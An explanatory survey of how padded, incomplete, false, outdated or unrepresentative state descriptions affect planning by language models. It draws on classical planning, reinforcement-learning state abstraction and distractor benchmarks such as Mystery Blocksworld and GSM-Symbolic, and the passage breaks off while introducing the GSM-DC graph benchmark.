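# How irrelevant, missing and wrong state information affects planning by language models

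## What a planning model is told about the world

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. For decades, special-purpose programs did this using descriptions that engineers wrote by hand in a formal notation. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now plan from ordinary prose to direct robots, edit software and operate other programs. Such a model gets its information about the world only through text, which may include irrelevant facts, omit relevant ones, or contain statements that are false or out of date.

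The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects which actions are possible and what they lead to. The *state description* is the text a model receives about the state, including the history of earlier actions, tool results and any lists of objects.

### The planning problem

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, write a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, s₀, g⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. T is the transition function, which gives the state that follows from each state and action. The world starts in s₀, and the goal g is a condition that a state can meet. A plan is a list of actions. It solves the problem if carrying them out in order from s₀ ends in a state that meets g.

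A language model never receives this tuple. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, it receives a prose description of what kinds of things exist and what each action does, then the objects, the goal and the known facts about s₀, and finally a list of action names with the arguments each one takes. A separate program, the simulator, holds the true state, executes the plan and works out the consequences. A plan counts as successful only if it succeeds in the simulator, so one that follows correctly from the prose can still fail.

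Planning programs worked from descriptions that differed from the world long before language models existed. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its description of the world was a list of logical statements: the robot is in room R1, a box is in R2, door D1 connects R1 with R2, door D2 connects R2 with R3. Each action had a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list to add. For example, going through a door required the robot to be in the room on the near side, deleted the robot's old location and added the new one. Given the goal of having a box in R1, STRIPS planned to go through D1 and push the box back through it. The program also stored the facts that the plan's preconditions depended on, which did not include the fact about door D2. Because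 a real robot's actions sometimes fail, a second program, PLANEX, checked during execution whether the steps so far had produced the expected results.

### One parcel, five faulty descriptions

A variation on that errand helps distinguish the ways a description can go wrong. A robot stands in room A beside a parcel that belongs in room C. A door leads straight from A to C, but it is locked and the robot has no key. The doors from A to room B and from B to C are open. The best plan has four actions: pick up the parcel, move to B, move to C, and put the parcel down. If the direct door were open, the robot would need only three actions.

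| Description | What the text contains | How it compares with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | The correct facts, plus thirty other objects: chairs, lamps, a stapler | All true, and the four-action plan is still the best |
| Incomplete | The rooms and doors, with no mention of the lock | All true, but the deciding fact is missing |
| False | "The door from A to C is open" | The door is locked |
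| Outdated | "The door from A to C is open", from a reading an hour old | True at the time; someone has since locked it |
| Unrepresentative | "The door from A to C is usually open", from a count on weekdays only | The count is correct, but today is Sunday and staff lock the door at weekends |

If none of the thirty objects is the key, they are *irrelevant information*, which means that adding them does not change which actions are best. An irrelevant fact that a researcher inserts to test a model is a *distractor*. The other four texts are *misspecified descriptions*, which omit, misstate or misrepresent a fact on which the best action depends.

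This difference helps show whether a failure comes from the model or from the description it was given. Padding would not affect an ideal planner, so a model that plans worse because of it has a weakness of its own. With the other four faults, even flawless reasoning can send the robot to a locked door. The remedies also differ, since deleting text may help with the padded description but cannot supply missing information about a lock. The last two faults come with information that a careful reader could use, namely the time of the reading and the days of the count. Without its timestamp, the outdated description has exactly the same wording as the false one.

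Even true and harmless facts might cause a language model problems because of how it processes text. The model splits its *context*, all the text available to it when it produces its next output, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines information from different tokens through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design underlying today's language models, defines attention as a weighted sum. The model compares a "query" from one position with a "key" at each position it can draw on, and the better the match, the more that position contributes. When choosing the robot's next move, a model that works well gives the words about the lock a large weight and the stapler a small one. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so any weight given to added text leaves less for the rest. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic,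 the developer of the Claude models, describes an "attention budget" and gives the number of pairs formed by n tokens as n², which is a million for a thousand tokens and a hundred million for ten thousand. A model can learn to give the stapler almost no weight, so the mechanism alone is not enough to determine how much harm the stapler does.

### Acting, reading the result, acting again

A model that writes a single plan needs only one description of the world, but an agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, works from a description that changes as it goes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model builds a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After each tool call, the program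 runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model writes a message for the user. *ReAct* (2022) is an early version of this pattern in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Reasoning doesn't change the environment or return an observation, so the model has to act to get new information about the world.

The prompt in such a loop mostly grows. Before the user types anything, it contains instructions, tool definitions, rules on file access, the current folder and the type of command shell. A single request can then add hundreds of tool calls. Codex also avoids rewriting earlier text, because OpenAI's servers can reuse their previous computation only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. If the working folder changes, Codex usually adds a message with the new folder and leaves the old message in place, so the model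 has to go by the later one. When the text nears the context window, the maximum a model can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

How many actions an agent plans before it observes the world again is a separate design choice. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,209 test cases, defines the two main options. In *holistic planning*, the model receives the request, the instructions and the tools, and writes the entire plan in one pass, including every tool call, its arguments and the reason for it. In *step-wise planning*, the model receives the record so far, including what the tools returned, and chooses only the next one to three actions.

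Suppose both kinds of planner receive the parcel description that omits the lock. The holistic planner writes all three actions of the direct route before the robot has moved, and the plan fails at the second. Someone must then call the model again and report the failure. The step-wise planner may well send the robot to the same door, but the failed attempt enters its context before it chooses the next action, and B is still available. It needs more calls to the model and has a longer record to read each time.

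### Writing the plan or writing the problem

There are also two ways to employ the model. As a planner, it writes the actions itself. As a formalizer, it translates the prose into a formal problem, and conventional planning software, the solver, computes the actions. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain its two parts: a domain file defines the types of objects, their possible relations and the available actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The robot's movement between rooms could look like this:

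```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?x) (open ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?y) (not (robot-in ?x))))
```

A solver's guarantee covers only the files it receives. PDDL normally uses a closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the initial state is treated as false. If the model writes the domain as above and the task file omits the door between A and C, the solver treats that door as shut and sends the robot through B. If the model instead makes "not locked" the precondition and the file omits the lock, the solver sends the robot through the locked door. The same gap in the prose thus leads to opposite plans, depending on a seemingly trivial choice of wording. Huang and colleagues note that such a formalism also has no easy way to express that a door might be open.

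The stronger language models have quickly caught up with classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 newly generated tasks directly in PDDL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best of three classical planners solved 234 within its half-hour limit per task, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini used far more computing power, and its plans aren't guaranteed to be valid, so the researchers checked every plan with separate software. Even the best systems failed on about a third of the tasks. However, these tasks came with complete and correct descriptions. A bad description can lower the success rate of a model that plans well under those conditions more than that of a model that would have failed anyway.

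Translation into PDDL also works well in favourable cases. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally, and each model was correct more than 92 percent of the time. Ambiguous wording and limits in the formal domain accounted for some of the failures. This result covers only goals, and a formalizer that must also write the initial state has more to get wrong. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, note that standard benchmark descriptions often correspond one-to-one with the PDDL they should produce. Informal descriptions, such as a caretaker's notes about a building, are less likely to match it so closely.

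### What the agent cannot see

Under full observability, the description contains every fact that planning requires. *Partial observability* means that the agent cannot see the whole state and must infer the rest or look for it. In Coin Collector, one of Huang and colleagues' test worlds, the model has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The partially observable version names the current room and the coin's room but none of the connections between rooms. The model discovers these by trying to move and reading either a description of the room it reaches or an error message. The model can at least see that the connections are missing, whereas the parcel description that leaves out the lock looks complete and gives the robot no reason to check.

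*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the classical treatment. Its example is a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it after every action and observation. In a smaller example, four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to step east, it moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise, but stays put if it would hit a wall. It starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely. If it tries to step east once and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for those squares, from west to east, become 10, 45 and 45 percent. If the same thing happens again, the probability that it is on the easternmost square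 rises to 74 percent.

The parcel robot's belief about the direct door is a single number p, the probability that the door is open. A move between rooms and a failed attempt at the door each count as one move. The detour takes two moves. Trying the direct door first takes one move if it is open and three if it is locked, an average of 3 − 2p, which is less than two whenever p is above one half. If the weekday count found the door open nine times in ten, trying it first takes 1.2 moves on average. That calculation is correct for weekdays, but on Sundays the door is always locked, so trying it first always takes three moves.

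Trying the handle is also a way of finding out, and Kaelbling and colleagues therefore do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, apply the same framework to language models. On their account, a model forms something like a belief from the task description and the history of actions and results, although it has not been explicitly trained to update probabilities. The belief becomes inaccurate when the history contains too little evidence or when actions do not have the effects the model assumes. In one of their test worlds, a robot arm misses every commanded position by the same distance, and in another, the command "left" moves a robot to the right. A description can therefore misrepresent the transition function T as well as the starting state.

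Agents also differ in how they handle the part of the world they can't see. Huang and colleagues call an agent conservative if it relies only on facts it has read or observed, and aggressive if it fills each gap with an assumption and plans all the way to the goal. This distinction resembles the one between step-wise and holistic planning, but it concerns which facts a plan may rely on, regardless of its length.

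### Where the faults come from

Irrelevant information also reaches models in ordinary use, through tool definitions and tool results. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup that connects an agent to five common workplace services. The definitions of their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts, and Anthropic has seen such definitions reach 134,000 tokens. An agent looking for error patterns in a ten-megabyte log file may load the whole file when it needs only the counts. It may also read more than 2,000 expense items to find the two or three employees who overspent their travel budget.

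Omissions often come from attempts to keep the text short. Anthropic warns that a summary of a long session can drop a detail that turns out to matter only later. Outdated statements come from stored copies. An agent that searches an index of documents finds them as they were when someone built the index, and a file it read at the start of a session may have changed since. False statements come from sensors and labels. In another of Fang and Ke's tests, the agent must mix a colour from paint tubes that may be mislabelled.

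Unrepresentative facts are the hardest to spot, because each one can be accurate for the data it summarizes. In Coin Collector, some models received statistics such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8". Huang and colleagues computed these figures from the same floor plans they used to test the models, so the percentages matched the test. Last year's traffic counts may not match the conditions a warehouse robot faces now, and average flight delays may not match those on the trip a travel agent program is planning.

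## When a fact is irrelevant, and how its effect is measured

The parcel robot's best plan depends on whether the direct door is locked, not on the thirty chairs and lamps. Many facts are harder to classify, so researchers need a rule for which facts should not affect the plan before they can fault a model for reacting to an added one.

### The best actions, with and without the fact

Let d be a state description, and let A*(d) be the set of actions that an ideal planner would consider best if it knew only d. An added statement x is irrelevant if A*(d + x) = A*(d). The definition is based on the description rather than the world because a false statement changes nothing in the world, so a definition based on the world would count every false statement as irrelevant.

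Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, have long studied a closely related question: which features of a state can the program ignore? They write Q*(s, a) for the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If every move costs the parcel robot one point, the value of a route is minus the number of moves it takes. (Picking up the parcel and putting it down cost the same on every route.) Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five conditions for ignoring a feature, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate. Three of them matter most here:

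- *Model irrelevance* is the strictest. The feature affects neither the reward for any action nor what the action leads to, apart from the ignored feature itself.
- *Q\* irrelevance* allows the results of actions to differ, as long as the value of every action stays the same.
- *Policy irrelevance* is the loosest. Values may change, but some action must remain best.

Another condition, between Q* irrelevance and policy irrelevance, preserves the best action and its value but lets the values of worse actions change. The differences show up if room A also has a conveyor belt that carries the robot to room D or room E, depending on a switch. Both rooms are two moves from C, so the belt route takes three moves, while the route through B takes two.

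| Added fact | Effect at the start | Strictest condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| The stapler is red | None | Model irrelevance |
| The switch sends the belt to E, not D | The belt leads elsewhere, but the route still takes three moves | Q* irrelevance |
| The belt is slow, so the ride counts as two moves | The belt route costs four instead of three | Best action and its value preserved |
| The floor in B is wet, which adds half a move | The best route costs 2.5 instead of 2 | Policy irrelevance |

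All four facts are irrelevant under the rule above, because going to B remains the only best choice. A planner can dismiss the stapler immediately, but it must do some arithmetic to find that the wet floor doesn't matter. So a model that chooses the belt after reading about the floor may have miscalculated rather than lost track of the task.

Ignoring a feature that is only policy irrelevant can also be unsafe. According to Walsh and colleagues, planning without the feature still gives an optimal policy under the four stricter conditions, but it can fail under policy irrelevance. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show why with a task of two decisions. At the first decision, one action gives a smaller immediate reward but leads to the better of two situations. The same action is best in both situations, so the feature that separates them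 never changes the best choice. Without the feature, though, both first actions seem to lead to the same situation, so the learner takes the larger immediate reward and misses the best policy, even though following that policy doesn't require the feature.

Jong and Stone's definition is also looser than the rule about sets of best actions. A feature is policy irrelevant at a state if at least one action stays best whatever value the feature takes. Suppose the robot had two equally short routes, through B and through F, and then read that the floor in F was wet. Going through B would still be best, so the wet floor would be policy irrelevant. But the set of best actions would shrink from both routes to B alone, so a model that switched from F to B would be responding sensibly.

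### Cases that test the definition

Some facts matter only if the first plan fails. Suppose the key to the door between B and C is in room B. The door is open, so the four-action plan doesn't use the key. If the door sometimes slams and locks, the key could become essential, but the best first move is still to B. The key is therefore irrelevant to a step-wise planner choosing that move, but a planner that must write down in advance what to do if the door locks needs to know about it.

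Jong and Stone used a standard example, a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a grid of 25 squares and drives to one of four landmarks. The destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. Their statistical test, applied to values from 25 separate training runs, detected that the destination was irrelevant before pickup and relevant afterwards. A program that deleted the destination at the start because it did not yet matter would later lack the information needed to deliver the passenger.

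A statement that contradicts the evidence is relevant because it can change which action is best. If the parcel description reports that the door from A to C is locked and someone adds "The door from A to C is open", the best action depends on how much the planner trusts each sentence. This is true even if the researcher knows that the added sentence is false, because the model doesn't have that information. By the earlier calculation, trying the direct door first is better once the probability that it is open exceeds one half.

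An extra tool that could also do the job fails the rule for a more harmless reason. If the robot also has a trolley that can carry the parcel in the same number of actions, the set of best actions grows. A scoring program that accepts only the original plan would then record an error when the robot used the trolley.

Weak evidence should change a planner's beliefs but not necessarily its actions. Suppose the robot puts the chance that the direct door is open at 30 percent, then reads a report that is 1.25 times as likely if the door is open as if it is locked. The chance rises to 35 percent, and the detour is still best. Three such reports, if independent, raise it to 46 percent, and a fourth raises it to 51 percent, at which point the robot should try the door. The four reports are therefore relevant together, although each would be irrelevant alone. After the first report, a model should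 change its stated probability but keep the same action.

When two statements contain the same information, each can be irrelevant given the other even though the pair is relevant. Jong and Stone note that duplicating a feature that always matters has this effect. If a description mentions a lock twice, someone who checks its sentences one at a time could approve deleting both mentions.

### Whether a reader may presume relevance

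People normally expect a speaker to have a reason for mentioning something. The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation as part of a cooperative principle. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists the principle's four maxims: give the right amount of information, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed a presumption of relevance, under which an utterance implies that it is worth the listener's effort to process.

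A distractor deliberately breaks this expectation. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which concerns questions about images, no longer counts a question as "Grice-optimal" when someone adds information from the image that leaves the answer unchanged. One can therefore object that when a model uses a distractor, the test penalizes it for interpreting language as people ordinarily do.

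A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), raises this objection to *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which researchers at Apple added "seemingly relevant but ultimately irrelevant information" to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The intended answer is 190. The blogger suggests that if a friend asked this in a pub, the remark about size might imply that the small kiwis don't count. When the blogger warned ChatGPT that test questions can contain misleading, irrelevant information, it answered 190. This test used only one question and was not repeated without the warning, so it shows that the model could ignore the remark, but not that models usually make this error because they assume the remark is relevant.

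Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In the *dilution effect*, adding uninformative facts to informative ones makes people's judgments less extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) reports that the effect did not appear when the experimenters cast doubt on whether the usual rules of conversation applied. *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalyses the same data and finds at most weak support for a conversational explanation.

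Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (*The dilution effect*, 2017) tried to remove the experimenter as the apparent source of the facts. Their participants read about an assault case and rated the probability of guilt before and after hearing from witnesses. Testimony that the defendant had threatened the victim raised the average rating from 59 to 66 percent. Among participants who also read that he took long strides and wore bright clothes, the average fell from 63 to 61 percent. The difference between giving informative testimony alone and adding irrelevant testimony to it was statistically significant across the study. However, the witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, and a second experiment found no dilution when the reliable witness gave that testimony. Jurors may also presume that a court hears only relevant witnesses. The study therefore weakens the conversational explanation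 but does not rule it out.

The objection may hold for word problems, but it is much weaker when an agent reads its own logs. Nobody chose the 2,000 lines of an expense table or the names in a folder listing for their relevance to the current question. The program returned everything that matched a command. Kemmelmeier made a similar argument about people, noting that dilution also occurs in accounting audits, where the source of the information may even intend to deceive. But an agent's context also contains text that someone chose to include. A user who writes "the blue folder is from last year" probably mentions this for a reason, and a capable agent should read that sentence differently from a line in a folder listing.

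This affects how researchers should test models. If a model solves a word problem only after a warning about irrelevant facts, its failure without the warning may come from how it interpreted the problem. But if it fails in the same way on a listing whose contents no one chose for it, the failure is a fault on either account.

### Planning problems with the names changed

The hardest case for the definition is wording that is formally irrelevant but that models still use. The standard example is Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Its four actions are to pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal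 is to put orange on red. The shortest plan is to unstack yellow, put it on the table, pick up orange and stack it on red.

Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but changes the names. For example, "pick up" might become "attack", "unstack" might become "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty might become "harmony". Since the prompt still contains every rule, each plan in one version corresponds to exactly one plan in the other. A conventional solver treats names as arbitrary labels, so renaming does not affect it. Drew McDermott introduced such renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of a particular domain.

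In an early study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 600 problems in PDDL without a worked example. It solved 106 with the ordinary names and 3 with misleading ones. When the problems were written in plain English, it solved 210 with the ordinary names and 1 with misleading ones. The researchers concluded that the model was matching patterns rather than reasoning. They also gave ordinary Blocksworld problems to 50 people, 39 of whom found a valid plan. They report no human results for the renamed version, which people might also find much harder.

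*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random strings as names. None of the older models tested reached 5 percent on the problems with misleading names. The random-string version also used a different prompt format, so the names may not explain all of the further drop.

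Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated the structure of the problems from the meaning of the names more carefully. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the action and relation names with meaningless tokens. The rules, goals and shortest plan length stayed the same. At these five levels, Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, produced valid plans for 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40.0 percent of the problems, respectively. It never refused to answer. The extra failures came from actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state.

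Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. That fits the design, but some of the failures could come from miscopying unfamiliar action names rather than misunderstanding what the actions do, because their scoring program rejects a plan if even one action name doesn't belong to the renamed domain.

The kind of replacement name also matters. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, on 300 puzzles with 15 sets of substitute names. Its accuracy was 96 percent with ordinary names, about 35 percent with the original misleading set, and between 5 and 47 percent across all the substitute sets. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested reversible actions such as "open" and "close". Unconnected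 words lowered accuracy less. With random strings, the model recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and reasoned for about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000, so the researchers excluded that set from their analysis of the model's internal workings.

They also examined how the model recovers from misleading names by recording its internal vectors for each action word at intervals during its reasoning. Vectors for the same action under different names grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, by which point the model largely represented "attack" as picking up a block. When the researchers inserted these later vectors into early stages of the reasoning, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43 percent. The model was thus learning the new meanings as it reasoned, although imperfectly and over thousands of tokens.

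Meaningless names now affect the strongest models much less. In the larger test by Corrêa and colleagues, who replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks and stayed close to the best classical planner. It reasoned for longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It also recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so familiarity may have helped it there. In the other four domains, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

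In a sense, an ordinary name such as "pick up" is a duplicate of the kind Jong and Stone describe. It suggests that the hand must be empty beforehand and full afterwards, which the rules also state. A reader may need the name if some rules are missing, but otherwise can do without it. A misleading name is formally just as irrelevant but suggests the wrong rules. Sensitivity to names is therefore a weakness when the rules are complete, as they are in Blocksworld, but it helps a model interpret everyday descriptions that leave most of the rules unstated. Because of this sensitivity, removing irrelevant text could make a model's plans worse by deleting wording that it had been using.

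### Measuring the change

The basic measurement is a paired comparison, in which a model attempts the same problem with and without the added fact. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 problems without the fact and 60 with it. The drop is 20 percentage points, or 25 percent of the original successes. Both figures are correct, but they can rank models differently, as the results from Corrêa and colleagues show:

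| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 | 231 of 360 | 3.9 | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 | 152 of 360 | 14.7 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 of 360 | 93 of 360 | 17.8 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 360 | 0 of 360 | 5.6 | 100% |

GPT-4.1 looks fairly robust when the drop is measured in points, but only because its score was already low. Its relative drop is 100 percent. Relative drops can exaggerate the effect when a model solves few problems, since going from two successes to one is a 50 percent drop caused by a single problem. Reporting the scores with and without the irrelevant fact lets the reader calculate either measure.

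Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in a total. A fall from 80 to 60 correct answers could mean that 20 problems went from right to wrong, or that 40 did while 20 others went from wrong to right. The first pattern suggests a consistent harmful effect, and the second suggests a much less stable model. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in one domain after renaming but four more in another.

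Confidence in a result also depends on how many problems changed outcome in each direction. In the study by Debnath and colleagues, the number of solved problems fell from 27 to 16 out of 40 when everything was renamed. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 52 to 80 percent with ordinary names and 26 to 55 percent after renaming, were calculated separately, although both conditions used the same problems. If 11 problems newly failed after renaming and none newly succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand experiments. If 24 newly failed and 13 newly succeeded, which gives the same totals, the probability would be about one in ten. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, recommends routine statistical tests for such comparisons and uses *GSM-Symbolic* as its case study.

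Researchers can also count changed decisions, whether or not the new decision is wrong. This can reveal sensitivity that a success rate misses. Many models give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice, so researchers need to measure that variation as a baseline. Only changes beyond it suggest an effect of the added fact. A second control, which replaces the fact with neutral filler of the same length, helps separate the effect of the fact's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

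Some changed decisions matter more than others. The value lost by choosing action a in state s is the highest available Q* in that state minus Q*(s, a). If the parcel robot takes the conveyor belt, it loses one move, and if it switches between two equally short routes, it loses nothing. Tests that record only whether a plan is valid do not measure this loss. In the PlanBench example with the orange block, GPT-4 needlessly moved the red block to the table first and reached the goal in six actions instead of four, but the benchmark still counts the plan as a success.

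These measures are informative only if the modified task still has the same solution. Researchers can check this by computer when the problem is stated formally. Debnath and colleagues used only problems that an exhaustive search had solved, translated the model's renamed actions back to their original names, and executed them step by step. If the task is written in prose, someone has to work out the best actions for both versions, and it is easy to add a sentence that subtly changes the question.

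The scoring should also separate wrong plans from claims that no plan exists. On Blocksworld problems with random names, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible and correctly identified only 16 percent of the impossible ones. A score based on valid plans alone counts both kinds of error as the same failure, although their effects can differ. If the parcel robot's planner falsely claims that no plan exists, the parcel stays in room A, whereas a wrong plan may send the parcel to the wrong room.

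## Irrelevant facts inside a stated problem

School arithmetic problems are convenient for measuring distraction because each has one correct answer and contains everything needed to find it. Most researchers take problems from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500, and add a statement that should not change the answer.

### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test called GSM-IC from 100 problems that models of the time could already solve, using templates to insert one irrelevant sentence into each. The sentence could be on or off the topic, mention a relative of a character or a stranger, and contain a number close to those in the problem or far from them. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence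 says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

The full set has 58,052 versions. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Codex, an early OpenAI code model. With any prompting method, each model solved all versions of at most 18 percent of the problems it had solved in their original form. This measure is strict because one wrong answer disqualifies a problem. With forty versions of each problem, a model that got 96 percent of them right, with random errors, would pass only about one problem in five. When the researchers drew 20 answers per problem, the best method produced at least one correct answer 99.7 percent of the time, so the models could produce the right answer but did not do so consistently. Results depended on how much wording the added sentence shared with the problem, but hardly on the size of the number it contained.

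*GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant clauses that look relevant. The kiwi problem comes from its NoOp set (short for "no operation"), which has 100 templates, each with 50 sets of names and numbers. The added clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7 to 18.0. Putting eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the clause, did not restore accuracy in the stronger models that the researchers tested this way, though it helped some weaker ones. The Apple researchers concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

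Much of the statistical criticism of this work concerns a different claim, that accuracy also falls when only the names and numbers change. The Apple researchers concede that this result is not significant under the ICLR blog post's assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which explained half of the remaining cases. But they did not examine the added clauses, and a drop of 32 points is far too large to be explained by sampling.

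The wording of the clauses is a more serious problem. One question has someone buy ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models counted only the items kept and answered $39. This example is doubtful because "if" usually introduces something the listener should take into account. Another example is clearer. It asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90, even though the question asks what he should pay "now".

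### Auditing the clauses

Apple did not release the NoOp questions, so later researchers had to write their own. The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes one such attempt, and Benjamin Sturgeon published the data on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 945 questions that was meant to be irrelevant, but GPT-5.5 judged that only 117 of the clauses were. The drop in accuracy that Apple had found reappeared on the full set of 945 questions, but on the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two percentage points, which is at most two or three questions.

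Some of the rejected clauses did change the answer. In one, officials later counted three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Others look harmless to a careful reader, such as the weight that the same bags "used to contain" last season. The audit removed every clause that one strong language model found doubtful, so it probably also removed the ones most likely to mislead other language models. When Opus did the audit, it passed more of the clauses (36 percent), and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. This strengthens the result, but the same objection applies to any audit by a language model.

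Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the NoOp test with controls. For each NoOp clause, they made two neutral fillers of matching length, one that put the same numbers into a harmless description and one without numbers. They tested three open models from 2024, which wrote out their reasoning, on 5,000 questions per condition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost compared with the original questions.

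| Model | Filler without numbers | Filler with the same numbers | NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Of the 17 points that Llama lost, about one is due to the extra text, another four to the presence of extra numbers, and the other twelve to what the clause seems to mean. Either poor reasoning or a presumption that the clause is relevant would produce this pattern. Qu and Gomes chose each clause by hand from three candidates, but they checked only a sample of the finished questions, so the ambiguity objection applies to their test too.

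They also located the failure inside Llama, which passes its internal vectors through 80 layers. They took questions that the model got right with filler but wrong with the NoOp clause, and copied the vectors from the filler version into the failing run. Up to layer 22, this fully transferred the effect of the filler version, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that the model selects which operations to perform between those layers, before it fills in the numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that each compute their own version of the weighted sum described earlier. Doubling the output of 134 heads that counteracted the use of the clause corrected 51 percent of the failures. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19 percent, so some of the wrong answers must have been easy to change.

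### Problems built as graphs

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built irrelevance into the structure of each problem to avoid arguments about wording. Each problem in their test, GSM-DC, is a graph whose nodes are quantities. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. The graph has no loops, so a program can always order the quantities so that each comes after those it depends on.

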